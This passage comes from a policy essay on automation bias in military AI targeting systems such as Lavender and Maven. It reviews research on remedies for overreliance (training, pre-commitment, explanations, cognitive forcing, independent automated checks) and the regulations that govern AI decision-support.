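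The conditions reported in Gaza should have made officers more reluctant to follow the AI. Participants in the replica were most reluctant when expected civilian harm was high, and more reluctant when they had less detailed information. According to +972 Magazine's sources, officers checked little beyond the target's sex, in strikes where 15 or 20 civilian deaths were considered acceptable. If those sources are right and officers felt the same reluctance as the participants, something must have overridden it.

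The most likely explanation is that participants in the experiments could refuse a strike, whereas the officers reportedly had to treat Lavender's classification essentially as an order. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how institutions can produce this result without anyone trusting the machine. A list of targets leaves out the alternatives, including not striking at all, and a short time limit makes approval a formality. Lushenko (2023) writes in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that American officers, too, can support the use of systems they don't trust, which he considers a serious problem.

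It is also possible that the officers in Gaza were not averse. B., the officer who described the 20-second check, said he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier. People's answers to a researcher may not match how they act in the first weeks of a war, and a sample of 2,015 personnel from across the military may not resemble the few hundred who staffed the target centre.

Researchers could use the replica to help decide between these explanations by putting half the participants under the rules and pressures reported in Gaza. If that group approved far more strikes than the others but rated the system no more trustworthy, orders and pressure would be enough to explain quick approvals by people who distrust the system.

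## What reduces misplaced reliance

Remedies such as better training or a better screen can help staff who are free to refuse a system's advice, but they will not help an officer who has orders to approve a list. They act on different causes of error, and most take time or lead people to reject some good advice along with the bad.

### Training and exposure to failures

Training aims to correct what operators believe about a system and how often they check it. In Skitka's simulator, lessons about automation bias cut commission errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors.

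Experiencing an aid's failures may reduce misplaced reliance more than hearing about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, though they did not check everything. The experiment was too small and too short to show how long the habit lasts. Since people tend to stop checking an aid that is always right, operators would probably need regular exposure to failures rather than a single course.

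The failures analysts see in training also matter. In Dietvorst's experiments, people abandoned a model that forecast better than humans did after watching it make mistakes, so a course full of glaring errors could teach analysts to distrust a system in all conditions. A course that showed an image model succeeding in the desert and failing in snow would teach them when to check its output, and they would probably reject good advice less often.

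Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and they use Tesla as an example of what can happen without them. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers were misusing its Autosteer function. A software update added more prominent alerts and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But Tesla required no training, and drivers could easily skip the written summary of the changes. Four months later, US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

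Certifying every user of a military system would be expensive. More than 100,000 people use Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and a two-day course for 100,000 people would take 1.6 million hours, or about 800 working years. Certifying only the people who nominate, check or approve targets would cost far less.

Operators also respond to what their superiors hold them accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka's group in which people made fewer omission and commission errors if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. People who had to answer only for how well they tracked a moving target showed no such improvement. A targeting officer whose superiors count strikes is like the people judged on tracking. Making that officer more accountable could increase errors unless the superiors also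 count mistakes.

### Recording a judgment first

An operator who records a judgment before seeing the machine's advice can compare the two. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool's help. Those who gave a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The procedure seems to have made them more reluctant to accept advice in general, without making them better at judging it.

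Recording a judgment before seeing a machine's advice doesn't always make people reluctant to change their minds. Holbrook's participants had already answered when the robot disagreed, and they still reversed their answers more than half the time. They could no longer see the evidence, so recording a judgment first probably helps most when the evidence stays on the screen.

If analysts spend five minutes judging each case before they see the model's recommendation, 200 recommendations add nearly 17 hours of work. Analysts also can't make this advance judgment about a launcher that only the model has noticed. The software could show them that part of the image without a label and have them record what they see. It could mix in parts the model did not mark, so that being shown a part doesn't hint that the model marked it.

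### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation can help people tell good advice from bad, or it can make them accept more of both. In a hypothetical example, operators review 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations under three conditions.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 0.51 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80 | 63 | 0.51 |
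| Explanation they can check | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |

Both explanations raise operators' acceptance of correct advice to 80 percent, so the two would score the same in a trial that used only correct advice. But the persuasive explanation does not make operators better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Many real explanations seem to persuade people even when the AI is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more.

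Explanations can also help people judge when to rely on an AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit from a maze with a simulated AI's help. When the maze was hard, an explanation reduced over-reliance if it made the AI's answer easier to check. When an AI identifies a missile launcher, the equivalent might be a link to the original image with the date it was taken. A statement that a man's phone contacts "resemble those of known militants" gives an analyst a reason to agree with the AI but very little to check.

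A persuasive explanation can still be useful if the system is reliable. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommendations are right. At the rates in the table, the persuasive explanation leads operators to accept 18 more right recommendations and about two more wrong ones. This improves outcomes unless a wrong action does nearly eight times as much harm as a right one does good. But the explanation may remain just as persuasive after the system's accuracy falls.

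Showing operators a system's uncertainty helps them decide which cases to check. Jovchevski and colleagues note that automation bias tends to be worse when people get no information about confidence in individual cases. But the display helps only if the scores are accurate, unlike those of the Air Force's missile-recognition program. Even an accurate score may not cover what the operator needs to know. A model could be 99 percent sure, and right, that an old photograph shows a naval building, even though the building has since become a school. In that case, the operator would learn more from the image's age than from the score.

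### Questions and counter-evidence

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before accepting a system's advice, for example by making them wait for it, ask for it or answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 participants. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with only showing an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. A tired analyst with a long backlog of files might look for a way around the delay.

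Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other forms of friction. A reflection machine prompts the operator with questions, such as why the system made a recommendation and what else could explain the data. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the recommendation, either that the data behind it may be unreliable (an undercutting defeater) or that there is evidence for a different conclusion (a rebutting defeater). Their case for using these tools against automation bias rests mostly on argument and has not been tested in military targeting.

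They concede several problems. Reflection takes time, so it won't suit decisions that must be made in seconds. Operators may learn to type a stock answer, which would make the questions another formality. Too many defeaters could overload operators or lead them to ignore all of them. Jovchevski and colleagues see less risk of automation bias in questions, because a question does not assert a fact. But the choice of question can still steer an officer toward holding fire ("Could this be a school?") or toward striking ("Could this target escape?").

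The warnings that US commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike were undercutting defeaters. They marked the information as old but did not show what was wrong with it. A rebutting defeater would have shown the recent image of children in the yard beside the label "naval facility". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. Such a warning would also have been harder to dismiss as routine, although commanders who had decided to save time might have dismissed it anyway.

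### Changes at US Central Command after Minab

After the strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven on dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more open-source intelligence about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

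These changes address the best-supported cause of the mistake. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database. Military experts told Semafor that, under the former practice, human reviewers looked over the targets in the last day or two before a strike and sent one for computer-vision analysis only if they noticed an anomaly. The software therefore could not catch an error that the reviewers had missed, whereas a check that runs on every target could.

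Automated checking can save a lot of work. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list are civilian sites that the database records as military. Software compares each record with a recent image, catches 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 49 sound targets. At half an hour each, analysts can check the 65 flagged targets in about 33 hours, compared with 500 hours to check the whole list by hand. The main drawback is a short delay to the 49 sound targets.

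Four errors remain, and they look safer than before because they have passed a check. An officer who treats the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound risks an omission error. A second automated check could catch about three of the four if it were equally good and independent of the first. It would also flag about 47 additional sound targets and add some 25 hours of work. If it used a similar model on the same image, it would probably miss the same four errors, and the officer would see two reassuring results instead of one.

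A second check is independent only to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. Running a different program on the same old photograph achieves very little. Software that searched public maps and websites for the building's name could have found the school even if every military image was out of date. The Decoder describes a similar proposal, in which an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps would send anomalies to a person. Hiding the first result from the second checker also helps, because the checker might otherwise look for reasons to agree with it.

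Separate data can still mislead, since a public map may be as old as the military database, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school to keep it off a target list. Analysts should treat a conflict between sources as a reason to investigate, because a rule that automatically removed every target with a conflicting label would reject some sound recommendations.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. A similar weakness kept the analyst's 2019 note from reaching commanders. If Maven flags a school and nobody changes the central record, another unit using the same record may put the school back on a target list. The warning has to reach someone with the time and authority to correct the record.

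More software may not replace the people who did targeting work, because someone still has to investigate what an automated check flags. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review of a strike on an Iranian school listed staffing cuts among the causes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, recalled that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

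### What the rules require and whom they bind

The main rules and proposals differ in whether they cover AI-DSS at all.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Weapons that let people exercise appropriate judgment over force; senior review of some autonomous weapons | The US Defense Department |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Training that reduces the risk of automation bias, among other measures | Nobody legally; endorsing states make a political commitment |
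| UN expert group's 2025 draft on autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control suited to the context | Nobody, unless states adopt it |
| Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the US defence bill | Human authority over lethal force | The Defense Department, if it becomes law |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposals | Accountability, review, logging, training and acquisition standards for AI-DSS | Nobody, unless the Defense Department adopts them |

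The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, so it does not cover AI-DSS. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials but no major new limits. Little is known about how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. After the rewrite, officials declined to discuss particular systems.

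The Pentagon is also revising the directive. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave it 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions. Even with clearer weapons definitions, the directive would not cover AI-DSS unless the Pentagon also widened its scope.

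The Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision-support systems. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. This is a sensible minimum, but training is among the weaker remedies when nothing else changes. A state could meet the provision and still give its trained analysts 20 seconds per target.

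The UN group's draft covers weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus on the end of the targeting process has drawn attention away from other uses of AI that may have more influence. They recommend practical guidance and training, along with binding norms or technical standards for the human role in the use of force.

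*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the effort in Congress. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A law that keeps formal authority with people would stop a commander from handing the final decision to software, but it would not by itself have prevented the strike on Minab, where a senior officer had that authority.

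Rosen and Anderson-Samways address effective authority more directly. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI-DSS and to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also call for a mandatory legal review of these systems, and for operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If that took five minutes at each of four stages, 1,000 targets would occupy about 33 people for a ten-hour day. A force could provide those people, but only if it planned staffing around the time careful review takes as well as the number of targets.

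Their acquisition standards would require systems to resist manipulation and reliably follow commanders' intent. The standards could also require developers to declare what they cannot explain about a model and provide a readable record of its reasoning. That record is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Otherwise, it may be just another persuasive explanation. Logs let investigators find out which system nominated a target and what the officer saw, though they do not prevent a wrong approval. Central Command could not establish even which system nominated the target in the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

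Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies decisions on whether to go to war, writes that institutions need people who challenge assumptions. A targeting cell could give one reviewer the sole job of finding the case against each target. That reviewer would also reject some sound targets, so a force would need to check rejected targets as well as approved ones.

### The objection to human approval

Some critics argue that human approval can do harm by making an automated process look legitimate. If an officer approves everything, the signature adds no protection, but it lets the institution say a person decided. The approval step may also discourage commanders from paying for other safeguards. Jovchevski and colleagues go further, arguing that an error is morally more troubling when a person in the loop defers to the machine than when a fully autonomous system with explicit authority makes the same error,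 because the person was there to exercise judgment.

The objection is strong where a system was bought to increase output, because an approver who slows it down works against that purpose. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that armed forces currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

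Defenders of human review can reply that it works when people have time, evidence and the power to refuse. The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had all three. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could refuse to fire but had about a minute and almost no independent evidence. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the officers who checked Lavender's lists lacked all three.

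A force can check whether its reviewers have these conditions by measuring how often they reject wrong recommendations in archived cases and by looking at how refusing recommendations affects officers' careers. If it can't provide the conditions, it should stop counting the reviewers' approval as a safeguard. It would then have to judge the system as if no one were checking it, and hold the commanders who set the system's thresholds and quotas responsible for the results.
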